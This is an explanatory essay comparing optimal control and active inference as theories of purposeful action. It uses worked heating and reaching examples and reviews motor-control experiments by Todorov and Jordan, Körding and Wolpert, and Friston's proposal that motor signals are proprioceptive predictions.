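# Active inference and optimal control: do agents need cost functions?

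## Cost functions, generative models and free energy

Optimal control and active inference are two mathematical accounts of purposeful action in animals, people and machines. Optimal control grew out of engineering and applied mathematics in the 1950s, largely through the work of Richard Bellman and Lev Pontryagin. It explains an agent's actions as minimizing some total cost. Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston of University College London and his colleagues have developed it since the late 2000s. In this account, the agent has a probabilistic model of what it will sense, and it acts to make the model's predictions come true.

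Costs have long been used to explain behaviour, usually as reward or utility, which is cost with the sign reversed. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) lists utilitarianism, expected utility theory, game theory, statistical decision theory, optimal control and much of modern economics as approaches that rely on reward maximisation. Friston and his colleagues make the large claim that a theory of action can do without costs, and their critics reply that the cost is still there under another name. Judging between them requires some knowledge of the mathematics on both sides.

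### Optimal control

Suppose an agent controls the heater in a room whose state $x$ is either cold or warm. Its action $a$ is to run the heater or leave it off for the next hour. The transition probability $T(x'|x,a)$ is the chance that the room will be in state $x'$ an hour later, given its current state and the action. Heating makes a cold room warm by the next hour with probability 0.8 and always keeps a warm room warm. Without heating, a cold room always stays cold, and a warm room becomes cold with probability 0.3.

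A cost function assigns a number to each state, outcome or action, with lower numbers being better. Here it might assign 3 to every hour in the cold and 1 to every hour of heating. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Solving the problem means finding a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. (A plan is a different object, a fixed sequence of future actions. Much of the active inference literature uses the word "policy" for plans, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.) The difficulty is that an action taken now changes which costs come later. Bellman dealt with this by defining a value function $V(x)$, the best total cost or reward still obtainable from state $x$ onward; where the total is a cost, engineers also call it the cost-to-go. The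 Bellman equation ties the cost-to-go at one time to the cost-to-go one step later:

$$V_t(x) = \min_a \Big\{ c(x,a) + \sum_{x'} T(x'|x,a)\, V_{t+1}(x') \Big\}$$

The best total from the room's current state is this hour's cost plus the expected best total from its state next hour, with the action chosen to minimize the sum. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, write the equation with rewards instead of costs, so they maximize the sum. Boneh and Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, which is usually needed in problems without a last step. They also show how to get the optimal policy from the value function by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest expected value in the next state.

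When there is a last step, one can work backwards from it. In the final hour, heating can no longer reduce later costs, so the cost-to-go is 3 for a cold room and 0 for a warm one. One hour earlier, a cold room is worth heating, at 3 + 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 against 3 + 3 = 6 with the heater off. A warm room is not, since the heater costs 1 and the expected cost of going cold is only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. One hour before that, however, a warm room is worth heating too, at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 against 0.3 × 4.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.01 with the heater off. This precaution follows from the two costs and the recursion, without a separate rule. Much of the appeal of optimal control is that a short statement of what is bad yields detailed instructions about what to do.

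An agent that sees only a thermometer faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions change hidden states that the agent must infer from noisy observations. The usual remedy is to treat the agent's probabilities over the hidden states as the state and to average the costs over them. For continuous problems, the standard tractable case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise). *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2020) describes it as a Kalman-Bucy filter, which estimates the hidden states, combined with a linear quadratic regulator, which controls them. Todorov, who works on models of biological movement, values it for its efficient solutions but lists what it leaves out: musculoskeletal dynamics are generally nonlinear, the criteria that matter for behaviour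 are unlikely to be quadratic everywhere, and motor noise depends on the size of the signal.

### Active inference

Active inference starts from a generative model, the agent's joint probability distribution $P(o,x)$ over observations $o$ and the hidden states $x$ that cause them. Modellers usually write it as a prior over states, $P(x)$, multiplied by a likelihood, $P(o|x)$. In this literature, an agent "believes" or "expects" something when its distribution assigns it a high probability, and neither word implies awareness.

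Put such an agent in the room with the thermometer. Let its prior give "warm" a probability of 0.9, and let its likelihood have the thermometer read correctly 80 per cent of the time. Then the model gives a cold reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and a warm reading the remaining 0.74. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives to an observation, $-\ln P(o)$. It comes to 1.35 for the cold reading and 0.30 for the warm one. (With a continuous signal, such as a temperature in degrees, the counterpart of the thermometer's reliability is its precision, the inverse of its variance, which sets how much weight the signal gets.)

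Surprise matters because of the free-energy principle, the wider thesis from which Friston and colleagues derive active inference. Living things stay within a small range of their possible states, and on this view they do so by keeping their surprise low on average over time. Surprise with its sign reversed is what statisticians call log model evidence, so an agent that keeps its surprise low is also gathering evidence for its own model.

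Computing surprise exactly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With two states that is trivial, and with a realistic number it is hopeless. Variational free energy is a computable substitute. The agent holds an approximate belief $Q(x)$ about the hidden states, and its free energy is

$$F = D_{KL}\big(Q(x)\,\|\,P(x|o)\big) - \ln P(o)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's belief and the exact posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. It measures how far the agent's belief is from that posterior, and is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The second term is surprise. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

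The agent can compute free energy, even though this formula appears to require quantities it cannot compute, because free energy also equals $E_Q[-\ln P(o,x)]$ minus the entropy of $Q$, where $E_Q$ is an average over the agent's belief. Both terms depend only on the joint model and the belief, which the agent has. Statistical physicists, and then machine-learning researchers, used free energy in this way to fit beliefs to data long before active inference was developed. Friston and his colleagues also let action minimise it.

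The agent can therefore lower its free energy in two ways, by changing its belief (perception) or by changing its observation (action). Suppose the thermometer reads cold while the agent still holds its prior belief, 0.9 for warm. Free energy is then 1.47, of which 1.35 is surprise and 0.12 is divergence. Changing the belief to the exact posterior, 0.69 for warm, removes the divergence and lowers free energy to 1.35. No further change of belief can lower it, because free energy can't be less than the surprise of the reading. If the agent runs the heater and the thermometer comes to read warm, surprise falls to 0.30, and free energy falls to the same figure once the agent updates its belief. In the equations of Friston and colleagues, the agent's internal states minimise the free energy of the observations received so far, and its action minimises the average free energy of the next one.

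Active inference differs from optimal control in its action term. A control engineer usually attaches the cost to the hidden state, which here is the actual condition of the room, whereas active inference scores action by observations. In this toy model, warming the thermometer bulb with a thumb would reduce free energy just as well as heating the room, unless the agent has another sense that can distinguish the two.

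The 2012 formulation also differs in what the agent has to know. It does not use $T(x'|x,a)$, the effect of actions on hidden states. Instead, it gives the agent probabilities for the direct sensory consequences of its actions, so that the agent "knows" that if it moves it will sense movement. Researchers in motor control call anything that predicts the effects of a motor command a forward model, and anything that finds the command for a desired effect an inverse model. Part of the later argument depends on which of these a brain requires. A second scheme in the same paper adds hidden "control states" to the generative model, which represent the agent's future actions and let it plan. Current versions score each plan by its expected free energy, which combines expected fit to preferences with expected information gain.

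### The disputed claim

The prior of 0.9 in the room model is much higher than someone forecasting the temperature of an unheated house in January would choose. But it makes warm readings unsurprising, so an agent that minimises surprise will run the heater. A distribution over outcomes or states that guides action in this way is called a preference prior, and active inference uses it in place of a cost function.

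The disputed claim is that expectations replace costs and inference replaces optimisation. On this view, the agent avoids bad outcomes because its model makes them improbable, not because a cost function penalises them. It finds its actions by fitting beliefs to a model, the same process that explains its perception, rather than by a separate search for the lowest total cost.

Minimising free energy is an optimisation in the mathematical sense, so the phrase "replaces optimisation" needs qualifying. Friston and colleagues hold that the agent minimises a bound on surprise rather than cost-to-go. Critics respond that surprise, like a cost, assigns a number to every observation, with lower numbers being better. Control as inference is a family of methods that turns costs into probabilities and finds actions by computing a posterior distribution. *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (Imohiosen,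 Watson and Peters, 2020) shows that active inference can be framed as a partially observed form of control as inference, provided that the cost is defined on observations.

In the toy model, the agent is still 69 per cent confident that the room is warm after a cold reading, because one number serves as both its preference and its estimate of the facts. Modellers can separate the two. For example, the model in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has one distribution for how states produce observations and another for "prior preferences" over future observations.

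### What "needing a cost function" can mean

People who argue about whether agents need cost functions are often asking different questions. The first is whether the agent represents a cost in its neurons or its code and uses it to choose what to do. The second is whether an observer can describe the agent's behaviour as minimising some cost. The third is whether a designer has to write down a cost to get the behaviour they want.

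The answers can differ even for an ordinary device. An engineer could solve the heating problem above on paper and store only the result in the device, as a small table that gives the right action for each condition of the room and each hour remaining. The engineer would need a cost function to work out the table, but the device would not contain one. An old thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch, doesn't contain one either, though an observer can still describe it as keeping the gap between the temperature and the set point small. Its designer chose a set point but never wrote a cost function, unless choosing a set point counts as writing one, which is roughly the question in dispute.

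Of the three questions, the observer's is the easiest to answer yes to, perhaps too easy. Friston and colleagues complain that the reasoning here is circular, because optimal behaviour is defined as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever function optimal behaviour maximises. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics, which concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Any such rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, but the pair need not be unique. In the heating problem, suppose an observer sees the agent heat a warm room with one hour still to follow. The agent may put the chance of the room going cold at 0.3 and the cost of a cold hour at 4, or it may put the chance at 0.4 and the cost at 3. Either way it expects to lose 1.2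 by leaving the heater off and 1 by running it, so it runs it. The observer cannot tell from that choice which description is right. So a successful description in terms of costs is weak evidence that the agent has any costs inside it, and the same goes for expectations.

Much of what the two camps write seems less contradictory when we separate what the agent computes with, what its designer wants, and how an observer can describe its behaviour. When Friston and colleagues define active inference by a list of ingredients and remark that it includes no reward or cost functions, they are describing what the agent computes with. In the same paper, they simulate a car that has to park on a hillside too steep for its engine. There they act as designers and specify the goal themselves, although they write it as a prior belief that the car will end at the parking place with zero velocity. *Active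 Inference as a Model of Agency* is mostly about the observer's description. Its thesis is that any behaviour that meets certain physical assumptions about how biological agents interact with the world combines exploration and exploitation in one canonical way. An animal could fit that description without containing anything like the formula.

It is easy to confuse whether an agent computes with a reward function and whether its designer has to specify one. The 2026 paper on spike-based belief propagation, for example, states that active inference "does not require an explicit reward function", a few lines after introducing a distribution that encodes "goals" for future observations. The statement is defensible if it is about the agent's computations, which consist of messages between probability distributions with no separate reward signal. It is much harder to defend if it is about the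 designer, because somebody had to choose that distribution with the desired behaviour in mind.

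## The case that purposeful action minimises a cost

In the heating problem, the agent heats a warm room as a precaution when two more hours are to follow. If the room is then insulated, so that without heating it goes cold with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same recursion gives a total cost of 1.3 for heating the warm room and 0.73 for leaving the heater off. The agent therefore drops the precaution, even though its cost function hasn't changed. An agent following a stored rule such as "heat a warm room early on" would keep wasting heat until somebody rewrote the rule.

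The main structural argument for costs is that a cost defines what counts as better or worse but leaves the means open. A single cost can therefore produce new behaviour when the body or the world changes, provided the agent learns of the change and solves the problem again. Many other models of movement need to be given the means, such as a path for the hand to follow.

The argument is especially strong for animals, whose bodies can do almost any task in many ways. Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, count about 600 muscles acting on more than 200 joints in the human body. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths and at many speeds, yet people reach in very similar ways. The goal of touching the cup does not explain this similarity, but the goal of touching it accurately and with little effort might, because it ranks the paths.

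Cost theorists also argue that evolution, development and practice all improve performance, so even a movement that is merely good enough comes from processes that move towards the optimum. This is a decent reason to expect movement to be near-optimal by some measure, but it doesn't establish which one.

### Optimal feedback control

Early models of this kind used the cost to plan a whole movement in advance and left a separate mechanism to hold the arm to the plan. In 2002, Todorov and Jordan, in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, did away with the plan. Their controller estimates the current state of the body from delayed and noisy senses, and computes each motor command from that estimate:

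$$u_t = -L_t\,\hat{x}_t$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated state, $u_t$ the command, and $L_t$ a table of feedback gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to each part of the estimate. Todorov and Jordan compute the gains by working backwards from the end of the movement, much as in the heating problem, to minimise a cost that adds task error to effort. They also account for larger motor commands being noisier. This makes the best gains depend on the quality of the estimates and vice versa, so they compute the two in alternation until neither changes.

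A small example shows what such a controller does differently. Two fingers press on a scale and have to produce 10 newtons between them. They are now pressing with forces $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the controller can change by $u_1$ and $u_2$. Let the cost be the squared error of the total plus a small price $r$ on the changes:

$$(x_1+u_1+x_2+u_2-10)^2 + r\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

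$$u_1 = u_2 = \frac{10 - x_1 - x_2}{2+r}$$

Only the total force appears in the answer. If the fingers press with 4 and 6 newtons, the controller does nothing. If they press with 4 and 7, it eases both by just under half a newton. A controller with a plan of 5 newtons per finger would intervene in both cases, which takes more effort and also makes the total less accurate, because every correction brings its own noise. (If each command has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma u$, the expected cost gains a term $\sigma^2(u_1^2+u_2^2)$. Noise then acts like a higher price on effort, and the denominator becomes $2+r+\sigma^2$.)

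Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, state the general rule that the controller corrects a deviation from the average movement only when the deviation interferes with the task. This would explain why people reliably achieve their goals with movements they rarely repeat in detail. On this account, the variability is part of the best strategy, and suppressing it would make performance worse.

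To test the idea, Todorov and Jordan asked people to move a hand through a series of 5 targets and, in a second condition, through 21 targets laid out so that the average path would be about the same. If people follow a planned path, the extra targets should make little difference to where along the path their movements vary. If they correct only errors that interfere with the task, their movements should vary less at the 5 targets than between them, and this difference should shrink with 21 targets. The difference did shrink, with variance falling midway between the original targets and rising at them. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall, because people who were simply taking more care would have become more consistent everywhere.

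The average movements in the two conditions differed slightly, so tracking a different planned path in each might still have explained the difference in variance. Todorov and Jordan therefore built a controller for each condition that tracked the subjects' average path and speed as closely as the noise allowed. The 5-target movement was faster and so noisier, but the controllers predicted a uniform increase in variance along the path, without the change of pattern seen in the subjects.

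A reanalysis of an older experiment showed the same effect. In that experiment, eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The difference between the highest and lowest variance along the middle of the path, divided by the mean, was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. This comparison is less direct because the paths in the two conditions did not match, but the experiment used six target layouts and eight curves, so one odd shape is unlikely to have produced the result.

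Mathis and Schneider (2021), in *Motor control*, call optimal feedback control the leading theory of how people and animals adjust their movements. They say it has an advantage over active inference because it needs no template of the trajectory. They also describe an experiment in which Takei and colleagues temporarily impaired two areas of macaque cortex by cooling them while the animals held a posture against sudden pushes. Cooling parietal area 5 made the limb end up further from its target without slowing the response, as happens in an optimal feedback control model when the state estimator gives too little weight to the senses. Mild cooling of the dorsal premotor cortex slowed the response without adding to the final error. Of the changes Takei and colleagues tried in the model, only reducing the feedback gain reproduced this.

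These results support a division of labour between an estimator and a controller, but they are much weaker evidence that the brain contains a cost. In Todorov and Jordan's scheme, a person or a learning process uses the cost only to compute the gains. After that, the controller multiplies estimates by gains and no longer needs the cost. Mathis and Schneider themselves call the theory phenomenological and say that how neurons implement its parts remains unresolved.

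### Measuring the cost of an error

Todorov and Jordan assumed a cost and compared its predictions with real movements. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert instead tried to measure the cost that people apply to pointing errors by adding lopsided noise to the task and seeing where people aimed.

Suppose the noise puts a cursor 1 cm to the left of where a person points on 80 per cent of trials, and 4 cm to the right on the other 20 per cent. The average displacement is zero, so someone who minimises squared error should point straight at the target, because squared error is lowest when the average lands there. Someone who cares only about the number of hits should point 1 cm to the right, which hits the target on 80 per cent of trials and misses on the rest. If the cost grows as the error raised to the power 1.7, the best place to point is about 0.4 cm to the right. An experimenter who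 controls the noise can therefore infer the cost from where people point.

Körding and Wolpert varied the lopsidedness and found that the cost rose roughly as the square of the error for small errors, and more slowly for large ones. A power function with an exponent of 1.67 ± 0.23 described their data well, as did an upside-down bell curve. The second curve flattens for large errors, so a person with that cost would treat large and very large errors as almost equally bad.

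*Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015) applied the pointing study's method to 24 people who tracked a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. Their control was much less precise, with a median error of about a centimetre before the experimenters added any noise, against 0.025 cm in the pointing study. The exponent was still similar, at 1.69, but the bell curve's width had to grow from about 2 cm to 17 cm to fit the new data. In both experiments, people's cost was close to, but not exactly, the squared error that modellers usually assume because it makes the mathematics tractable.

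### What coherent preferences imply

Economists were inferring utilities from choices between gambles long before anyone did it with cursors. The theorem behind the practice comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who presented it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. It is about preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with stated probabilities. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

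- The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to say that it is indifferent.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

The theorem states that if these conditions hold, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when $E_L[u] > E_M[u]$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and its values can be worked out from the agent's choices. For example, let a warm room have a utility of 1 and a cold room 0. If the agent is indifferent between a lukewarm room for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of warm and a 0.3 chance of cold, then the lukewarm room has a utility of 0.7.

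This gives cost theorists considerable support, because anyone who says that an agent has consistent preferences over risky outcomes, but that no utility function describes them, has to reject one of the four conditions. But the theorem derives the utility function from the preferences and does not show what produces them, which could be a utility function inside the agent, a set of habits or a table of answers. It also does not show that real agents meet the conditions. Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. These choices together violate the fourth condition. Deriving the hour-by-hour costs that Bellman's equation adds up from a utility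 for whole outcomes also requires further assumptions about time.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, which is why the choices can determine the utilities. An observer of natural behaviour isn't given the probabilities, and in the heating problem two different pairs of beliefs and costs led to the same action. This makes movement costs hard to measure in practice. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* reports that people's internal models of their own reaching errors differ from the true distribution in large and systematic ways. A researcher who assumes that people know how inaccurate they are may therefore mistake a false belief for an odd cost. Körding and Wolpert's method reduces the problem by imposing the noise from outside, although people still have to learn what the noise is like.

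### Costs fitted after the fact

Control theorists readily admit that they have often chosen the cost by looking at the movements it was meant to explain. Minimum energy accounts well for walking but fails for arm and eye movements. For arms, modellers turned to minimum jerk (jerk is the rate of change of acceleration) and minimum change of torque. These fit average reaches well, but it is hard to see why a nervous system would optimise smoothness for its own sake. A later proposal, minimum variance, gives a better reason for smoothness, since jerky movements need large commands, which are noisy. Still, if modellers may change the cost from task to task, showing that each movement is optimal for some cost explains little, and Friston's charge of circularity is fair.

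Todorov and Jordan openly report how they chose their model's settings. If the penalty on effort is too high, the best strategy is not to move at all, so they picked a value low enough to avoid unrealistic biases and high enough to have some effect. They then cut it a hundredfold for a simulated arm that needed much larger commands. They also scaled the noise until the overall variability roughly matched the data. They did not adjust the pattern of variance along the path in this way, so the experiment with 5 and 21 targets counts in their favour. The timing of the movement also supports them. They took its total duration from the data, but minimising the cost determined when the movement passed the three intermediate targets. The predicted times were 460, 750 and 1,050 milliseconds, and the measured times were 400, 720 and 1,040.

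Todorov and Jordan's argument is weaker for an experiment in which a visual distortion made straight reaches look curved. Their cost depends only on where the hand ends up, so it seems to predict that people would not change their path, but people corrected about a quarter of the apparent curve. They reply that the prediction depends on whether the nervous system attributes the discrepancy to vision or to the arm. That is reasonable, but they concede that equally plausible assumptions lead to quite different predictions, which makes the theory hard to refute.

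The cost people minimise can also depend on the feedback they get. According to *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, people who saw the size of their errors minimised approximately squared error, while people who learned only whether they had succeeded maximised their chance of hitting the target. People given both kinds of feedback minimised squared error, even though this meant hitting the target less often. So a person probably doesn't apply the same cost of missing in every task.

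The best reply to the charge is to fit the cost function to one set of data and use it to predict another. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* (Rigoux and Guigon, 2012) does this with a model that maximises reward minus effort, both discounted over time. With one set of parameters, chosen to give realistic speeds for ordinary reaches, the model reproduced how people redirect a reach when the target jumps and the hooked paths they make when a robot unexpectedly pushes the arm sideways.

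Their more striking test used marmosets and tamarins, which chose between one reward 35 cm away and three rewards up to 245 cm away. Rigoux and Guigon estimated how each species weighs effort and delay using only the time it took to travel the shortest and longest distances. From those estimates they predicted that tamarins would favour the larger reward at every distance, and that marmosets would do so only below 210 cm. The animals' choices followed this pattern. The test included only four animals of each species, and Rigoux and Guigon fitted one extra parameter to the choices, for how randomly the monkeys chose. But that parameter doesn't affect which option the model ranks higher, so they predicted the marmosets' change of preference from travel times alone.

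## The case for expectations in place of costs: movement

Every controller in the models above sends commands to the muscles, and a cost determines which commands it sends. Karl Friston's essay *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?* (*Neuron*, 2011) proposes removing both the commands and the cost. On his account, the signals that travel from the motor cortex to the spinal cord are predictions about proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement based on sensors in the muscles, tendons and joints. Spinal reflexes then move the body until the predictions are true.

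### From commands to predictions

In the standard scheme, when a person reaches for a cup, the brain uses an inverse model to find the command that would bring the hand there. The model converts the cup's position in the room into muscle lengths, and muscle lengths into commands. Many commands would work, so the brain uses a cost function to choose one. It sends that command to the muscles and a copy, called the efference copy, to a forward model, which predicts the sensory feedback. The brain needs this prediction because the actual feedback arrives late. It compares the two, corrects its estimate of where the arm is, and uses that estimate to work out the next command.

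The inverse model is the difficult part. A set of muscle contractions determines where the hand ends up, but infinitely many sets can put it in the same place, and the effect of each muscle depends on what the others are doing.

Friston keeps the forward model and drops most of the rest of optimal control. His agent has a prior belief about the path its hand will take, expressed as positions in the room. From this belief, its generative model predicts the signals from every sense along the way, including those from the stretch sensors in the muscles. The predictions about the muscles go down to the spinal cord, which compares them with the signals the muscles are sending. The difference excites the motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the difference is gone.

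The knee-jerk reflex uses the same circuit. A doctor's hammer stretches the tendon, sensors in the muscle signal that it has lengthened, and the muscle contracts to undo the change. The hammer changes the sensory signal while the prediction stays the same. On Friston's account, the brain starts a voluntary movement by changing the prediction, and the circuit then moves the limb until the signal matches it.

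This arrangement doesn't need an efference copy, because the descending signal is already a prediction of what the senses will report. The inverse model remains in a reduced form. Friston writes that motor neurons whose wiring suppresses these errors "effectively implement an inverse model". Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) explain in *Predictions not commands* that the inverse model of optimal control maps positions in the room to muscle states, and muscle states to motor commands, while active inference only has to invert the last step. That step is fairly easy, since the sensors in a muscle connect to the motor neurons of the same muscle.

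Friston also removes the cost function. Modellers had used costs such as jerk to choose among the many ways of reaching a cup, but Friston argues that "these problems are resolved by prior beliefs about the trajectory". On his account, people move smoothly because they expect to. A year later, Friston and colleagues extended the idea from paths to goals in general, replacing the policies of optimal control with prior beliefs about future states. Friston doesn't claim that the change saves any computation, writing that "there is no free lunch when replacing cost functions with prior beliefs". Whether inference is ever the easier problem is a separate question. His case for the change in movement is mostly biological. The brain already makes predictions for perception and the spinal cord already has reflexes, and together they might be enough to control movement.

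### A one-joint reach

Take an arm with a single joint, now at position 0, and an agent that expects to be at position 1. Call the sensed position $s$ and the agent's belief about its position $\mu$. The precision of the senses is $\pi_s$ and that of the prior expectation is $\pi_p$. If all the distributions are Gaussian, free energy is, apart from constants,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_s (s-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_p(\mu-1)^2$$

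The first term grows with the gap between the senses and the belief, and the second with the gap between the belief and the expectation. The belief that makes the sum smallest is a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\pi_s s + \pi_p}{\pi_s+\pi_p}$$

With both precisions at 1 and the joint at 0, the belief settles at 0.5, so the agent believes it is halfway to the target when it hasn't moved.

That leaves a gap of 0.5 between belief and sensation. *The Anatomy of Inference* describes two ways to resolve such an error in the signal from a muscle: the agent can revise its expectations, or it can move so that the signal changes. In the example, revising the belief further would only widen its gap with the prior expectation, so any further reduction has to come from movement. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* gives the rule for action, which in the notation of this example is

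$$\dot a = -\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\pi_s\,(s-\mu)$$

The left side is the rate at which the action $a$ changes, and $\partial s/\partial a$ is how much a small change in action changes the sensation. Suppose this derivative is 1, so that action moves the joint directly, and the belief settles much faster than the joint moves. The joint then starts moving at a speed of 0.5. By the time it reaches position 0.5, the belief has moved to 0.75 and the speed has dropped to 0.25. At position 1, the sensation, the belief and the expectation are equal, and the joint stops.

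If the prior expectation has a precision of only 0.25, the belief at the start is 0.2 and so is the speed.

| Position | Belief, prior precision 1 | Speed | Belief, prior precision 0.25 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both agents approach the same place, but the one with the vaguer expectation takes two and a half times as long to cover any given part of the distance. In this model, then, the expected position sets the goal and the precision of the expectation sets how vigorously the agent pursues it. (Once the belief has settled, free energy in the first case is $0.25(1-s)^2$, which has the form of a quadratic cost on distance from the target, and critics make a good deal of this.)

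The movement is not very lifelike. The joint is fastest at the start and then slows all the way, whereas a person's hand speeds up gradually until near the middle of a reach and then slows down. To reproduce that, the agent has to expect a moving position that itself starts slowly. Adams and colleagues include this in the theory by having the descending signals specify the velocity and acceleration of the movement as well as its end point. But much of what a model of reaching ought to explain is then built into the expected path.

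The factor $\partial s/\partial a$ is what remains of the inverse model. An agent with the wrong sign for it would move away from the target and keep going. The wiring of the reflex supplies the right sign in the body, but somebody has to provide it in a machine. Researchers have used active inference to steer a simulated robot's seven-joint arm to visible targets without a separate inverse model. They have also varied the noise in its vision and joint sensors to see when its reaches stay accurate. The scheme can therefore work with more than one joint, though the designers had to build a generative model whose predictions would lead the arm to the target.

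### How much of the path to expect

The task of pressing with two fingers for a total of 10 newtons is a harder test for the theory than moving a single joint. The optimal feedback controller made no correction when the fingers pressed with 4 and 6 newtons, but an agent that expects 5 newtons from each finger will correct them, as a controller with a fixed plan would.

But the agent doesn't need such a detailed expectation. Suppose it expects only that the total will be 10, all the precisions are 1, and the fingers are pressing with 4 and 7. The beliefs that minimise free energy are 3.67 and 6.67. The error is the same for both fingers, so they ease off at the same rate and stop at 3.5 and 6.5. The optimal controller does almost exactly the same with these two fingers. If they press with 4 and 6, neither the agent nor the controller does anything.

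So active inference can accommodate Todorov and Jordan's finding that people's movements vary less at the targets than between them. The agent would have to expect to be close to each target at about the right time, and have only a vague expectation for the stretches in between. But the finding counts against a strict reading of Friston's remark that prior beliefs about the path "uniquely determine" what the muscles should do. People don't correct every deviation, as an agent would if its precise expectations fixed every muscle length throughout the movement.

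The two theories still differ in how much they explain. Todorov and Jordan specified a cost for missing the targets and a cost for effort, and derived the pattern of variability and the timing of the movement from these costs. An active inference modeller who writes the same pattern into the precision of the expectation has described it, but to explain it they would need to show how the agent came to have that expectation rather than another.

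### Discounting the evidence of the senses

At the start of the reach, the agent's senses are correct and its expectation is false. If it believed its senses, it would conclude that it was at 0 and, with no error to correct, would stay there. To move, it has to discount the evidence that it isn't moving yet, which researchers call sensory attenuation.

If the strength of the reflex is fixed, speed is $\mu - s$. An agent whose prior has a precision of 1 and whose senses have a precision of 9 starts with a belief of 0.1 and barely moves. If it lowers the precision of its senses to 0.25, the belief rises to 0.8 and the joint starts moving eight times as fast. It cannot keep the precision that low, because it would then judge the position of its arm poorly. On this view, an agent lowers the precision of its senses to move and raises it again to perceive. An agent that lost this ability would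 have trouble starting a movement, as people with Parkinson's disease do. *Active inference and speech motor control* lists Parkinson's among the disorders to which researchers have applied the theory.

But the one-joint model shows that attenuation has to be selective. In the rule for action above, the sensory precision multiplies the error that drives the muscle. With a precision of 9 the starting speed is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and with 0.25 it is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Lowering the precision therefore slows the movement, because it weakens the reflex more than it raises the belief. For attenuation to help, the agent must turn down the signal that informs its belief while leaving the reflex at full strength. Nerve fibres from the muscles branch in the spinal cord, with one branch going to the motor neurons and another up towards the brain, so this is anatomically possible, but it is an extra assumption.

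People do feel their own actions less. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill and colleagues pressed on people's fingers and asked them to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with their other hand. They consistently pressed too hard, as though the force felt weaker when they produced it themselves. When they controlled the force through a joystick, they were accurate.

This fits active inference, but it also fits the conventional scheme, in which the forward model uses the efference copy to predict the touch and the brain subtracts the prediction from the sensation. An unexpected tap on a moving hand could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Lower precision should dull all sensation from the moving limb, including the tap, while subtraction should remove only the sensation that the movement causes. But the brain could do both, which would make the result hard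 to interpret.

### The anatomy of the motor cortex

Adams and colleagues looked at the connections between brain areas for evidence that would favour one scheme over the other. They used the visual system as their standard of comparison. There, forward connections carry signals from areas close to the eye to higher areas, and backward connections carry signals back down. Forward connections drive the cells they reach and mostly end in small patches in layer 4, the middle layer of the cortex. Backward connections modulate cells, changing how they respond to their other inputs. They avoid layer 4 and spread widely. In the cat, up to 30 per cent of the backward fibres to early visual areas branch to separate destinations, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the forward ones. Backward connections also make more use of NMDA receptors, which open only when the receiving cell is already active.

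According to the theory that the brain perceives by prediction, this asymmetry exists because backward connections carry predictions and forward connections carry errors. If the motor cortex sends predictions to the spinal cord, its descending connections should resemble the backward ones in vision. If it sends commands, Adams and colleagues argue, they should resemble the forward ones, because commands have to drive the muscles.

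A review of the published anatomy found that descending motor connections resemble backward connections on almost every test. Fibres from the motor cortex to the spinal cord spread out to many motor neurons in different muscle groups. About half of the descending input to the primary motor cortex acts through NMDA receptors. One premotor area greatly strengthens the output of the primary motor cortex without driving it. The exception is that backward connections in sensory cortex start mainly in the deep layers, while descending motor connections start more in the upper layers, as forward connections do. This upper-layer bias is weaker than in ascending motor connections.

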